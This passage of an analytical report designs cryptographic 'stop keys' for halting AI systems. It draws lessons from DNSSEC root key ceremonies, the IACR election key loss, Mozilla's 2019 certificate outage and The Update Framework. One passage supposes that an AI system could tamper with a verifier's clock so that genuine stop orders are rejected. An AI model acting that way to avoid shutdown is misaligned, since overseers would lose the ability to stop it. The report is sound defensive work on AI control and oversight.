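There is only a little evidence about how often keyholders are actually dishonest. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) states that after 14 ceremonies ICANN had not removed any of the 21 outside keyholders for lack of integrity. But even if 5% of the people who might be chosen were dishonest, there would be a one-in-three chance that all 21 were honest. ICANN also can only remove people whose dishonesty it discovers.

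The assumption of independence worries me less for the outsiders than for the staff, one might say, if one worked at ICANN.

ICANN or its affiliate normally employs the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers, so one corrupt manager or one secret legal order could affect all of them at once. Suppose the chance of that is 0.001. The conspirators would then need only three dishonest Crypto Officers, and if the chance of that is 0.0038, the combined chance is nearly 4 in a million, about forty times the figure when each person's dishonesty is independent. The Crypto Officers, who come from outside ICANN, are therefore the most important part of the design, because they are the only barrier that does not depend on ICANN's staff.

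The calculation also overstates the risk because it gives only the chance that enough dishonest people exist, and those people would still have to find one another. Anyone who approached a colleague would risk choosing an honest one, who might report it. A group that did form would then have to misuse the key in front of cameras or explain why the cameras were off.

### The chance that enough people come

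The same arithmetic works for availability if we replace each person's chance of being dishonest with their chance of being reachable in time. If that chance is 90% for everyone, at least three of the seven officers will be available 99.98% of the time, and each pair of safe controllers will have at least one member available 99% of the time. But the single administrator and the single witness are each available only 90% of the time, so everyone needed is available at once about 79% of the time.

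A 0.9 probability that each person is available may be fair for a ceremony scheduled months ahead. An emergency that allows only minutes could come when people are asleep, driving or on a plane, so 0.5 might be closer. At 0.5, at least three of the seven officers would be available 77% of the time, but the whole chain would be available only 11%.

The weak points are the roles with no substitute. With three administrators and three witnesses, the chain is complete 98% of the time if each person has a 90% chance of being reachable, and 33% of the time if that chance is 50%. Adding these substitutes also raises the chance of a conspiracy about eightfold, but from a very low level. For a key that somebody may need quickly, the greater availability is worth the added risk.

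Absence can also be deliberate. A dishonest administrator who cannot forge a signature alone can still refuse to open the room. If there is only one administrator and one witness, and 5% of people are dishonest, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them could block the signing this way. ICANN could replace the person and hold the ceremony later, but delaying the use of a stop key by an hour might be enough for an attacker.

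A stop key does not need safes that different people open, so its designers could use a single quorum instead of a chain. The table compares several rules under the same assumptions.

| Quorum | Enough dishonest holders to misuse the key (5% dishonest) | Enough reachable (90% each) | Enough reachable (50% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% | 50% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% | 12.5% |
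| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 99.999% | 94% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 99.98% | 77% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 97.4% | 23% |

Three of seven is better than two of three in every column, so adding holders can improve security and availability together. Five of seven is far safer than two of three and slightly more available when people are easy to reach, but much less available when they are not. The right threshold depends heavily on how reachable the holders are, which only unannounced drills could measure.

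The threshold could also vary with the order. Two of seven is too weak for an order that cuts off a hospital, since the chance of two dishonest holders is more than 4%. It might be acceptable for a brief pause that would do little harm if forged, with a larger quorum required to extend it.

Holders' absences may not be independent, just as their dishonesty may not be. If a telephone outage has a 1% chance of cutting off all seven holders at once, a three-of-seven quorum fails about one time in 100 instead of one in 5,700. Choosing holders in different time zones and giving each more than one means of contact would help more than adding an eighth holder in the same city.

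### When everyone must agree

Requiring every key holder to take part gives the best protection against conspiracy. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society for cryptographers, used this rule in its 2025 election. It ran the vote on Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots, and gave each of three trustees part of the key material for decrypting the result.

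Two of the three trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost a private key, so nobody could obtain the election result. IACR (2025) announced the loss on 21 November and called it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The society voided the election and started another, which was to run until 20 December. It also promised to require only two of the three trustees in future and to give them a written procedure.

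If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance of losing the result is 5.9% under the old rule, which required all three keys, and 0.12% under the new one, which requires two. However, two trustees can now conspire to decrypt votes, which previously would have taken all three. The trustees were specialists in cryptography, so knowing more about it would probably not have prevented the loss. Testing every trustee's key before voting opened might have, if the key was already missing by then.

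Unlike the society's election, which could be repeated a month later, a missed chance to stop an AI system cannot be recovered. Requiring every holder of a stop key to agree would also give each of them a veto. A bribed holder could claim to have lost the key, and the others might never learn whether that was true.

The same danger arises when the holders are organizations. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of the options the US government considered in 2008 before the root was signed, would have given each of several organizations a share of the KSK. A stop key could be split among a regulator, the AI company and an independent body. If all three had to agree, the company could block any stop. If any two were enough, the regulator and the independent body could together overrule the company, but neither could act alone.

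### Who the keyholders are

IANA calls the outsiders trusted community representatives. There are 21 of them, seven Crypto Officers for each of the two facilities and seven Recovery Key Share Holders, plus a pool of backups. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* calls for integrity, sound judgment and some understanding of the domain name system, and sets the goal of a geographically and culturally diverse group. Strong technical knowledge is not the main factor. Part of an officer's job is to notice when staff depart from the script and say so, which takes some confidence as well as expertise.

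Nobody from ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign may serve as a Trusted Community Representative (TCR). When ICANN chose the first 21 TCRs in 2010, it also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*. The department oversaw the root zone at that time, so these exclusions kept out everyone who already had power over the zone.

Many of the original volunteers stayed for a long time. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists Robert Seastrom as a Crypto Officer in Virginia from 2010 to 2025, and two officers in California served for the same fifteen years. Four of the 2010 group still serve. Somebody who has attended twenty ceremonies will spot an unusual step sooner than a newcomer. But long service also gives an attacker years to cultivate a keyholder, and keyholders may become friends with the staff they are supposed to check.

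Officers have no fixed term, but IANA can retire them after five years, starting with the longest-serving. It replaces at most one officer at a regular ceremony, so that experienced people always outnumber new ones. Share holders have no term limit. Dan Kaminsky's service as a share holder ended in 2021, and his successor did not start until 2022. The gap was manageable because only five of the seven shares are needed.

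The first keyholders paid their own expenses. In 2014, ICANN asked the public whether reimbursing them would harm their independence, and it now offers flights, accommodation and a stipend. The risk seems small, since covering volunteers' travel gives them little reason to help ICANN cheat, and a rule against reimbursement would favor people with rich employers.

Holders of a stop key would need more than travel money, because few people would stay on call at night for years unpaid. They might hesitate to stop the systems of an AI company that paid them, or to question the orders of a regulator that could dismiss them. An independent body could employ them with less pressure from either side if its budget were fixed in advance, perhaps from a levy on all the companies that the key covers.

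### Pressure on named keyholders

IANA publishes each keyholder's name and country. In the 2010 exchange that Amodio joined, another participant argued that this was necessary because ICANN would otherwise be asking the public to trust unnamed people on its word. Publishing the names lets outsiders check for hidden ties to ICANN, but it also makes it easier for a blackmailer to work out whom to threaten.

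Threatening a KSK officer would achieve little. The officer would still have to travel to the facility, where at least two other officers, four members of staff and the cameras would be present, and the officer does not choose what the HSM signs. No two current officers at the same facility are from the same country, so a government that put pressure on its own residents would normally reach only one of them. However, both facilities are in the United States, so American authorities could reach every officer who attends a ceremony.

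A stop-key holder who could approve an order from home would have none of this protection. An attacker could stand beside the holder and demand an approval, with no witness in the room. Under a three-of-seven rule, the attacker would have to coerce three holders at nearly the same time to forge an order, or keep five from approving to block a genuine one. Under a five-of-seven rule, the attacker would have to coerce five holders to forge an order, but would need to stop only three to block one.

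Keeping the holders' names secret would make the holders harder to find, but the public could not judge their independence. One compromise is to name a large pool of possible holders and keep secret which of them have active keys. Another is to name only the organizations that nominate the holders and have the auditor judge the holders' independence.

Holders could also have a second PIN that appears to work but raises an alarm. This would help if an attacker forced a holder to approve a stop, at least until the attacker noticed that the AI system was still running. It would not help if an attacker locked a holder in a room without a phone. Regular check-ins would cover that case better, since a supervisor could call a substitute as soon as a holder missed one.

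## How long a signing ceremony takes, in routine and in emergency

A signature from the DNSSEC root takes hours even when every keyholder is present and willing. IANA scheduled its 60th ceremony for 10 a.m. (18:00 UTC) on 11 February 2026 in El Segundo, and staff started the signing program at 20:06 UTC. The times come from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), where each log file's name includes the minute the log began.

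### From the door to the first signature

Participants could check in from 9:15. The people who control the safe room and its two safes open them. Staff then take out the HSM, the ceremony computer and its disk, and the Crypto Officers collect their smartcards. Eklund-Löwinder (2020) explained to a mailing list, in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, that each officer's deposit box needs two keys at once, the officer's and the administrator's.

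CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by a Verisign engineer, describes the next steps. Staff start the computer and connect the HSM with two cables, one for data and one for a running log of its activity. Three officers then activate the HSM with their cards. On 11 February the HSM's log began at 19:10, seventy minutes after the scheduled start.

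Staff next plug in a memory stick holding Verisign's request, a file prepared a month or two before the ceremony. The file contains nine lists of keys, each for about ten days, together covering the next quarter. The signing program checks the file, displays the dates and keys, and calculates its hash.

The participants still need to know that this is the file Verisign sent. If an attacker had swapped it for a file containing their own key, the KSK would be used to sign that key, and the attacker could then sign a false root zone without touching an HSM. A Verisign representative therefore shows identification and proof of employment, then reads out the hash of the file Verisign sent. The program displays the hash as 32 words, beginning in one case with "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur", because people easily mishear a long string of digits. Words of two and three syllables alternate,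 so a skipped word breaks the rhythm. Everyone compares the spoken words with the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

At ceremony 60, staff started the program at 20:06, 20:14 and 20:18. They needed three runs because IANA was replacing the KSK and preparing alternative signatures in case it had to reverse the change.

IANA usually sends the signatures to Verisign the next day, and Verisign checks them again before loading them into its systems. The signatures made on 11 February covered April to June, so there were seven weeks to spare. The timetable allowed until 3:30 p.m. for the whole ceremony, including lunch. Shutting down the HSM deactivates the key, and IANA's policy requires staff to seal any device or disk in a signed, numbered bag before leaving it unobserved. A stop order could go out while staff were still doing this closing work.

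### How much of the delay comes from the safeguards

IANA also brought a new backup HSM into service on 11 February, so the safeguards don't account for the whole two hours. Ceremonies with shorter agendas give a rough idea of how much time the safeguards take. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 12* (2013), *Root KSK Ceremony 15* (2013) and *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the last from the first months of the pandemic, list signing as the only objective. The table compares these three ceremonies with ceremony 60 and three other recent ones, using IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025), *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and the logs that IANA published after ceremony 62 in August 2026. All times are in minutes.

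| Ceremony | Business besides signing | Scheduled start to HSM log | HSM log to signing program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (February 2013) | None | 65 | 19 | 84 |
| 15 (October 2013) | None | 88 | 18 | 106 |
| 41 (April 2020) | None | 87 | 15 | 102 |
| 56 (February 2025) | Replacing two officers | 86 | 37 | 123 |
| 60 (February 2026) | Adding a backup HSM | 70 | 56 | 126 |
| 61 (April 2026) | Destroying two HSMs | 63 | 40 | 103 |
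| 62 (August 2026) | Destroying two HSMs | 72 | 49 | 121 |

Ceremonies with nothing else on the agenda took 84 to 106 minutes to reach the signing program. The safeguards therefore probably account for most of the 126 minutes at ceremony 60, and other business for 20 to 40. This is an estimate, because a ceremony may begin a few minutes late, and IANA has changed its HSMs since 2020 and the newer devices may take longer to prepare.

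In every case, more than an hour passed before the HSM log began. Checking and signing are much faster. At ceremony 41, staff signed three requests, each for a different quarter, starting at 18:42, 18:50 and 18:54. A full round of loading, checking and signing took between four and nine minutes.

The holders of a stop key could therefore keep the hash check, in which several people compare what the device is about to sign with what the sender intended, and still finish within the half hour OpenAI allows for the whole response. They would have to give up the safe room, the two safes and the deposit boxes, because getting through those and setting up the equipment takes at least an hour.

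### The weeks before the door opens

These times also assume that the participants are already in the building. Foley (2025), in *KSK Ceremony 60*, announced the February ceremony on 22 August 2025, 173 days ahead, and reserved the day after the ceremony as a backup. Planning normally begins six months in advance, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The policy requires IANA to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, which is short for volunteers who have jobs and live on several continents.

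In an emergency, IANA aims to restore its essential functions within 48 hours. Its plan, revised in October 2025, lists these functions: contacting everyone involved, receiving requests and returning signatures, generating a key, signing, and publishing a trust anchor. If IANA has lost the KSK or believes someone has stolen it, and cannot hold a ceremony soon enough, it must generate an interim key "using the best available means" and publish that key's trust anchor within the 48 hours. A regular ceremony must follow within 90 days to create a permanent replacement.

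After the new trust anchor is published, operators of verifying servers must have at least 30 days' notice to install it, because any server that lacks it when the signatures change will stop working. A complete emergency replacement would therefore take at least a month, even if IANA met its own target.

### Thirty-three days in hand

DNSSEC can keep working through such a delay because Verisign always holds signatures for weeks ahead. If every copy of the KSK failed, staff would find out by the next ceremony at the latest, and under the plan Verisign would then have signatures for at least 33 more days.

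The emergency steps just fit into that time. Suppose that on 12 August 2026, at ceremony 62, staff had found that no HSM or backup worked. IANA would have had until 14 August to publish an interim trust anchor, and 30 days' notice from then would have ended on 13 September. Thirty-three days of signatures would have lasted until 14 September, leaving only one day to spare. But 33 days is the minimum, and Verisign in fact had signatures until at least the end of September. If the operators of the verifiers had acted on the notice, internet users need not have noticed anything.

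The reserve gives no protection if someone steals the KSK. The thief could forge signatures immediately, and every server that had not yet switched to the new trust anchor would accept them. So slowness is tolerable for DNSSEC mainly when a key is lost or a keyholder is absent.

Verisign can build up this reserve because it knows months ahead what it will need signed. The request for April to June lists keys for fixed dates. But a stop order has to identify a particular system and the action to take, and usually nobody knows these until something has gone wrong.

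The root zone keeps working while IANA repairs a safe, but an AI system would keep doing whatever made someone want to stop it while the holders of its stop key repaired theirs. An order to withdraw a model because of what it might help people do could perhaps wait a day or two, so a slow ceremony might be acceptable in that case. But there is no equivalent of the 33 days for a system that is breaking into other computers.

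### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40, staff in El Segundo were fitting a newer lock to one of the safes. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced the delay the next day and said the safe's contents were not at risk.

In the talk *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity*, Davies (2020), the head of IANA, recalled the uncertainty that followed. The safe controller might have forgotten the combination or misdialed it, and locks of this kind impose increasingly long waits after wrong attempts. Nobody could see inside, and because both the lock and the safe resist tampering, a clumsy repair could have made things worse. The officers also had flights home to catch, and if too many left, the ceremony would have to wait until they could return.

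IANA decided to drill the safe open. In *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies scheduled the repair for Friday 14 February and the ceremony for 18:00 UTC on Saturday, but then had to postpone the ceremony again. The locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's defenses. Late on Saturday, Davies (2020) reported that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at about midnight UTC. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), staff had guarded the site in shifts and the visitors had spent three extra nights in hotels. It was the first time in ten years that IANA had delayed a ceremony.

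IANA had a complete second facility in Virginia, and *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony there. But the cards in Virginia belong to a different group of seven officers, and at least three of them would have had to travel. A backup site is of little use at short notice unless the people who can operate it are nearby.

The signatures were for the quarter beginning in April, so the four-day delay did no harm. A stop key behind the same lock would have been out of reach from Tuesday to Saturday. Its holders would need at least one working copy that did not depend on the same lock, building or people.

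### The ceremony without the officers

Two months later, the equipment worked but many of the officers could not travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options for the ceremony due in Virginia on 23 April. ICANN could hold it as planned. It could use the three officers who lived in the United States, but only two were free that day, and on any other date a single illness would have left too few. It could hold a ceremony in El Segundo with local staff and no officers in the room. As a last resort, it could stop signing the root zone and ask operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks.

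If ICANN could not hold a ceremony with the American officers by 8 May, it would turn to the staff-only version. If that ceremony had not happened by 19 June, its board would decide whether to stop signing. Without any ceremony, verifiers would begin rejecting genuine answers in July.

The organisers chose the staff-only ceremony and held it on the original date. Four officers each wrapped their box key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to a different member of staff in Los Angeles. Only three keys were needed, so the ceremony could go ahead if one went missing. According to The Register, staff were to leave the bags sealed until the ceremony so that each officer could check by video that their key was as they had sent it. Seven people attended in person, while the officers watched online and could raise objections through a private chat.

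ICANN limited the ceremony to signing, but the signing program still started 102 minutes late. Staff produced signatures for nine months instead of three, which removed the need for another ceremony that year. ICANN kept the later sets in secure storage and released them to Verisign on the usual schedule. *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) announced the same arrangement for February 2021, again with seven local staff and nine months of signatures.

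Arranging the 2020 ceremony took much longer than holding it. Davies told a mailing list on 26 March that IANA was concentrating on the staff-only option. An internal committee changed the rules on 6 April, and ICANN's board gave its approval on 16 April, a week before the ceremony. ICANN had designed its facilities so that staff could use them without the officers, but Davies admitted that nobody had properly defined when staff were allowed to do so. ICANN could take four weeks to settle this because it had until July. The holders of a stop key would have to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and who may declare one.

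Davies also called the dispersal of keyholders around the world "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Dispersal makes conspiracy harder in normal times, but four of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived outside the United States when governments restricted international travel. TechTarget reported that certificate authorities had similar trouble in 2020 because they too rely on meeting in person. The same trade-off would apply to a stop key if its holders had to meet, but distance would matter much less if they could approve an order remotely.

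### Drilling the boxes

The officers cooperated in 2020, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) also covers signing without them. Staff who cannot assemble enough officers should first look for another date before the current signatures expire. If there is time, the officers may send their keys ahead, as they did in 2020. Otherwise, staff film the event, prepare signed statements about what happened, and drill open the deposit boxes. They then match the hashes and sign as usual. Once enough officers can attend, IANA holds an extra ceremony to sign a fresh request and give them new box keys.

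Staff had drilled boxes before, although not for this purpose. By 2020 they had opened two that belonged to officers who had resigned.

When Davies described the plan, Myasoedov (2020) replied on the mailing list that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The next day Myasoedov added that staff could perform any operation with the KSK without the officers. Davies (2020) did not dispute this in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, but answered that trust should not depend only on the officers, because the annual audits and the public record of each ceremony support it too.

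Myasoedov was right about the mechanism. The HSM requires three cards but cannot detect who inserted them. All seven cards are in IANA's safe, and the PIN is public. The quorum stops a thief who has stolen an HSM without the cards, but for the staff who control the building it is only a rule, which they can break by drilling to get the cards.

This weakens the earlier estimate of the risk of conspiracy, about 9 in 100 million, which counted on the conspirators needing three dishonest officers. Conspirators who were willing to drill would not need any. On the same assumptions, the chance of finding a dishonest administrator, a dishonest witness and a dishonest controller for each safe is

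0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000024,

or about one in 42,000, which is 24 times the limit that ICANN claims. If one corrupt manager or secret legal order could direct all the staff, and the chance of that were 0.001, the officers would no longer reduce it at all. An off-site manager must also grant access to the ceremony room, so the conspirators would have to recruit or deceive that person too.

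However, they would leave behind drilled boxes, and probably alarm records and footage. Davies says in the talk that IANA designs mainly against undetected access, since it can replace the KSK after a break-in it knows about. By that standard, the officers' locks are adequate if they make a secret signing impossible, even though they cannot prevent an open one. This is a reasonable aim for the DNSSEC root, although the replacement key would take at least a month to reach every verifier.

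This arrangement is less satisfactory for a stop key, because a forged order could cut off a hospital within minutes, and the evidence of a drilled box would only help investigators afterwards. If a regulator kept all the holders' cards in its own safe, outside holders could make misuse visible but could not prevent it. To prevent it, each holder would have to keep their own card or signing key somewhere the regulator could not reach. But then nobody could stand in for a missing holder, which is how the cryptographers' association lost its election result.

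Any procedure for replacing absent holders can also be used against holders who refuse. Limiting what the fallback can do may help. For example, two holders and a duty official might be able to order a one-hour pause, with an automatic alert to all the other holders. A longer stop would still need the full quorum. A forged order would then do less damage, and in a real emergency the holders would have an hour to respond.

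### Firefox, May 2019

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once needed an offline root key on a Friday night with no notice. Firefox accepts an add-on (a small program that extends the browser) only if its signature leads back to that key. Mozilla keeps the key in an HSM and uses it every few years to certify an intermediate key, which stays online for everyday signing. The intermediate key's certificate expired at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 3 May 2019, and nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons began to fail as browsers made their daily checks. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

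Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* describes the repair. Signing every add-on again would have taken too long, so the engineers decided to issue a new certificate for the same intermediate key, with a later expiry date. This would make the existing add-ons valid again without changing them. But only the root key could sign the new certificate, so an engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the HSM. The first few certificates were not quite right, and testing each one took an hour or two.

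Mozilla began sending out the fix at 2:44 a.m., less than nine hours after it learned of the problem. The fix took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users, because Firefox checked for this kind of update only every six hours and many computers were switched off. Most users therefore got it about 15 to 21 hours after Mozilla learned of the problem. Some older versions did not get a fix until 24 May.

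The drive was probably not the longest delay. Repeated mistakes with the certificate may have taken longer, and so may distribution. If a data center checked for stop orders every six hours, an order would wait three hours on average, however quickly the keyholders signed it. Keyholders could avoid such mistakes by preparing and testing the wording of their orders in advance, and avoid the long wait by having verifiers check every few seconds.

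Mozilla also released a stopgap update that made browsers postpone rechecking their add-ons. It protected users whose add-ons had not yet failed, and Mozilla could release it without waiting for the new certificate. Mooney puts its release at about six hours after the expiry, roughly three hours before the full repair.

*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla staff knew when the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement. The team that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. The browser team knew that Firefox ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but may not have realized that it still checked those on the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested what would happen when the certificate expired. During the outage, staff were also unsure who was responsible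 for what and how to reach people, and no testers were on call.

Among other changes, Saint-Andre and Miller recommended setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates, which would have revealed the failure months earlier. Operators of systems that obey a stop key could do this just as easily by setting a test verifier's clock a year ahead, sending it a signed practice order, and checking whether it still stops.

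## Keeping the root key offline and delegating to keys held ready

Organizations that lock their root keys in safes also have signing work that cannot wait for a ceremony. Verisign has to sign the root zone again whenever an entry in it changes, and certificate authorities issue certificates around the clock. They do this work with other keys and use the root key only to certify those keys. The holders of a stop key could do the same, with a root key that they use a few times a year and delegated keys that duty staff can use within minutes. The drawback is that the delegated keys are easier to steal.

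### The working key of the root zone

The KSK signs only when the list of root keys changes, while the ZSK signs whenever any other data in the zone changes. Verisign's practice statement (2024) describes how it keeps the ZSK available. Verisign holds the key in networked HSMs locked in cabinets. Activating the key requires secret shares from at least three people, and it then stays active. Nobody with physical access to the HSMs may hold a share. Two sites independently sign each new version of the zone, so if one fails, the other continues without anyone stepping in.

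The quorum therefore controls who can switch the key on, but not what it signs afterwards. Verisign relies on one automated system to check the zone before signing and another to check the signed version against the trust anchor before Verisign sends it out. Automated checks suit a zone that changes often, but a stop key would sign so rarely that its holders could approve every order. An intruder on the network would then have much less opportunity to insert a false one.

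Verisign replaces the ZSK every quarter, and the ZSK's signatures on the zone's contents last 13 to 15 days. Under ICANN's rules, the KSK's signatures on the key lists may last no more than 21 days. These limits determine how long a stolen ZSK would be useful. CircleID reproduces the dates for the last quarter of 2022, when one key list took effect on 11 October and was valid until 1 November. If a thief had copied the ZSK on 12 October, Verisign had noticed at once, and ICANN had signed a new list within its 48-hour emergency target, the thief could still have kept sending the old list to victims for 20 days, because a verifier checks a list's signature and dates but cannot detect that a newer list exists.

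Verisign also held signed lists for the rest of the quarter that it had not yet published. A thief who took those as well could have used the stolen key until 10 January 2023, 90 days after the theft. A stolen KSK would have no fixed end date and would remain useful until the operator of every verifier had removed the old trust anchor.

### Intermediate keys and revocation deadlines

Certificate authorities face the same problem but can also revoke a certificate by publishing a signed notice that nobody should rely on it any longer. CA/Browser Forum rules (2026) let a root key certify intermediate keys, the authority's own equipment, and keys that sign notices about which certificates are still valid. An authorized person must give a direct command each time the root issues a certificate. The intermediate keys sign certificates for websites and can do so automatically.

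A certificate authority must revoke a website's certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has stolen the site's private key. It has five days for less urgent problems, such as inaccurate information in the certificate. If someone has stolen an intermediate key, the authority has seven days, a limit the CA/Browser Forum (2012) introduced by ballot.

The deadline is longer for intermediate certificates than for site certificates, even though a thief with an intermediate key can usually impersonate any website rather than just one. This is probably because intermediate certificates are harder to revoke. The authority may have to take its root key out of storage, and every site that depends on the intermediate key needs a new certificate or its visitors will see warnings.

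Revocation also takes time to reach browsers. A signed notice that a website's certificate is still good may be valid for up to ten days, so a browser that saved one just before the theft might keep trusting the certificate after the authority revoked it. The Forum recommends, but does not require, that software check for revocation. Browser makers can block a dangerous intermediate certificate through their own updates, which may be faster.

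The Forum is shortening certificates' lives, partly because revocation is unreliable. Until March 2026, a website certificate could last 398 days. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Authorities don't have to revoke certificates with very short lives, because the certificates will soon expire anyway.

All of these deadlines would be too long for a stolen stop key, because within 24 hours a thief could pause every system the key covers.

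### The Update Framework

Software makers have a similar problem with updates, because a thief who can sign a false update may take over every computer that installs it. The Update Framework is a specification for reducing this danger. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

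The framework divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. A computer looking for an update first downloads a short file, signed with the timestamp key, that identifies the newest snapshot file. The snapshot file gives the current version of every list of updates. Those lists are signed with the targets keys and contain the hash of each genuine update. The computer then downloads the update and checks its hash against the one in the list. A root file, signed with several offline keys, determines which keys belong to each role. It also sets how many signatures each role needs and how long they last, as Petrov (2026) explains in a guide to running such a system for Sigstore.

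The specification has users keep the timestamp key online because an automated process has to sign with it frequently. A thief who stole only that key could not approve a malicious update, because computers accept only files whose hashes appear in a list signed with the targets keys. At worst, the thief could hide a new update for a while by presenting old information as current. Every signed file has an expiry date, according to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, so a computer that keeps receiving the same old file will eventually reject it.

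Sigstore, the service for signing open-source software, has used this arrangement since 2021. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) described the plan for five keyholders to create their keys during a live stream. The keyholders now sign two or three times a year, and more often if something unexpected happens. They do not have to meet, because each reviews the changes, signs on their own computer and submits the signature online. Sigstore asks them to take their hardware tokens on long trips or say in advance that they won't have them. The same five people hold the root and targets keys, while the snapshot and timestamp keys are in Google's cloud. The specification recommends keeping the snapshot key offline, so Sigstore has given up a little security for convenience.

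In a March 2024 status listing, Sigstore's timestamp file was valid until 20 March, its snapshot file until 3 April and its root file until 12 September. The keys that sign these files can last longer. Short expiry dates stop an attacker who has only recorded an old file from using it after it expires. But a thief with the timestamp key could sign a fresh file every week until the keyholders, who act slowly, approved a new root file without that key. Sigstore notes that changing an online key in its test system also requires a root signing.

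Expiry dates create their own risk, as Mozilla found when an expired certificate disabled Firefox's add-ons. Thomson Reuters (2026), an information company that uses the framework, publishes a table of when each file expires and when signing should start. Its root file expires on 4 June 2027, and signing of the next one starts on 5 April, 60 days earlier. That margin is worth copying, though the company requires only one root signer, which would be far too few for a stop key.

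The framework's specification forbids using online keys for any role that computers ultimately trust for the files they install, so the keys that can be used quickly have very little power. This rule would be hard to follow for stop orders, because a delegated stop key must be both quick to use and powerful enough to halt a system. That makes it more like Verisign's ZSK or an intermediate key. Designers can still borrow the framework's expiry dates and its partial delegation, in which one role trusts another for only some of its files.

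### A two-level stop key

Suppose a safety agency covers 20 AI systems at ten data centers. Its root key stays in a safe, and the verifier at every data center stores the agency's trust anchor. At a ceremony each quarter, the keyholders use the root key to sign certificates for delegated stop keys. Each certificate lists the stop-key holders' public keys, how many of them must sign, which systems they may stop, which actions they may take, and when the permission starts and ends. The agency might issue the following certificates.

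| Holders | Signatures needed | Systems covered | Permitted actions | Certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty desk, with a separate key for each data center | 1 | All at one data center | Pause for up to one hour a day | 10 days |
| Senior officials | 2 of 5 | All 20 | Pause or shut down, with no time limit | 10 days |
| Restart panel | 3 of 7 | All 20 | Resume | 30 days |
| Revocation officers | 2 of 5 | None | Cancel duty-desk certificates | 90 days |

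The duty desk can act alone because a mistaken one-hour pause would do relatively little damage. If the danger is real, the desk has an hour to reach two senior officials, who can extend the pause. Neither the desk nor the officials can restart a system, so an intruder who stole their keys could not undo a genuine order, though one-hour pauses end by themselves.

The certificates cover places rather than named models because names are easy to evade. If the agency authorized its desk to stop "system 7" and someone moved a copy of the model to another cluster under a different name, the verifier would have to decide whether it was still system 7. Deciding whether a computer is in a particular building is much easier. But an order for a whole building would also stop harmless systems, so the order itself should identify a smaller target whenever the staff know one.

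The agency could sign a quarter's worth of ten-day certificates in one ceremony, just as ICANN already signs nine key lists at once for the coming quarter. Each key would get 13 certificates with start dates a week apart, and a separate custodian would release one per key each week. Successive certificates would overlap by three days, so the desk could still stop AI systems if a release was up to three days late. A thief who stole unreleased certificates couldn't use them without the private key.

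A verifier needs a trustworthy clock to tell whether a certificate has expired. If an intruder, or the AI system itself, could set the clock a year ahead, the verifier would treat every current certificate as expired and reject genuine stop orders. Setting the clock back would make the verifier accept expired certificates. The clock should be outside the control of the systems that the verifier can stop, and a large jump in its time should raise an alarm.

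### Counting the minutes

The next table gives an illustrative time budget for a shutdown that needs two senior officials. It covers the period from when a monitoring system raises an alert to when the verifier accepts the order. The figures are assumptions.

| Step | Good case (minutes) | Bad case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: a duty officer sees it and opens it | 1 | 5 |
| Decision: the officer and one official check the facts and choose an action | 6 | 15 |
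| Approval: a second official reads the order, and both sign | 3 | 12 |
| Delivery: the order reaches the verifiers | 0.1 | 1 |
| Verification: the verifiers check the signatures | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| Total | About 10 | About 33 |

People account for 99% of the time in the good case and 97% in the bad one. An ordinary computer can check a signature in less than a thousandth of a second, so a longer chain of certificates would add no noticeable delay. Reaching the second official in three minutes instead of 12 would save nine minutes, while making delivery and verification instant would save at most one.

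The fastest of the seven DNSSEC ceremonies described earlier took 84 minutes to reach the signing program, with the participants already in the building. Delegation removes that delay and the travel before it. People need most of the remaining time to understand what is happening and agree on what to do, and no signature method will shorten that. Even with delegation, the bad case exceeds OpenAI's half-hour limit by three minutes.

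The duty desk could order a one-hour pause faster because it doesn't need a second person's approval, which brings the total down to about 7 minutes in the good case and 21 in the bad one. The desk could save more time by preparing orders for likely emergencies, so that the officer only has to choose a system and confirm. It could also have a rule that doubt about a serious alert is enough reason to pause. OpenAI's procedure already works this way once the 30 minutes have run out.

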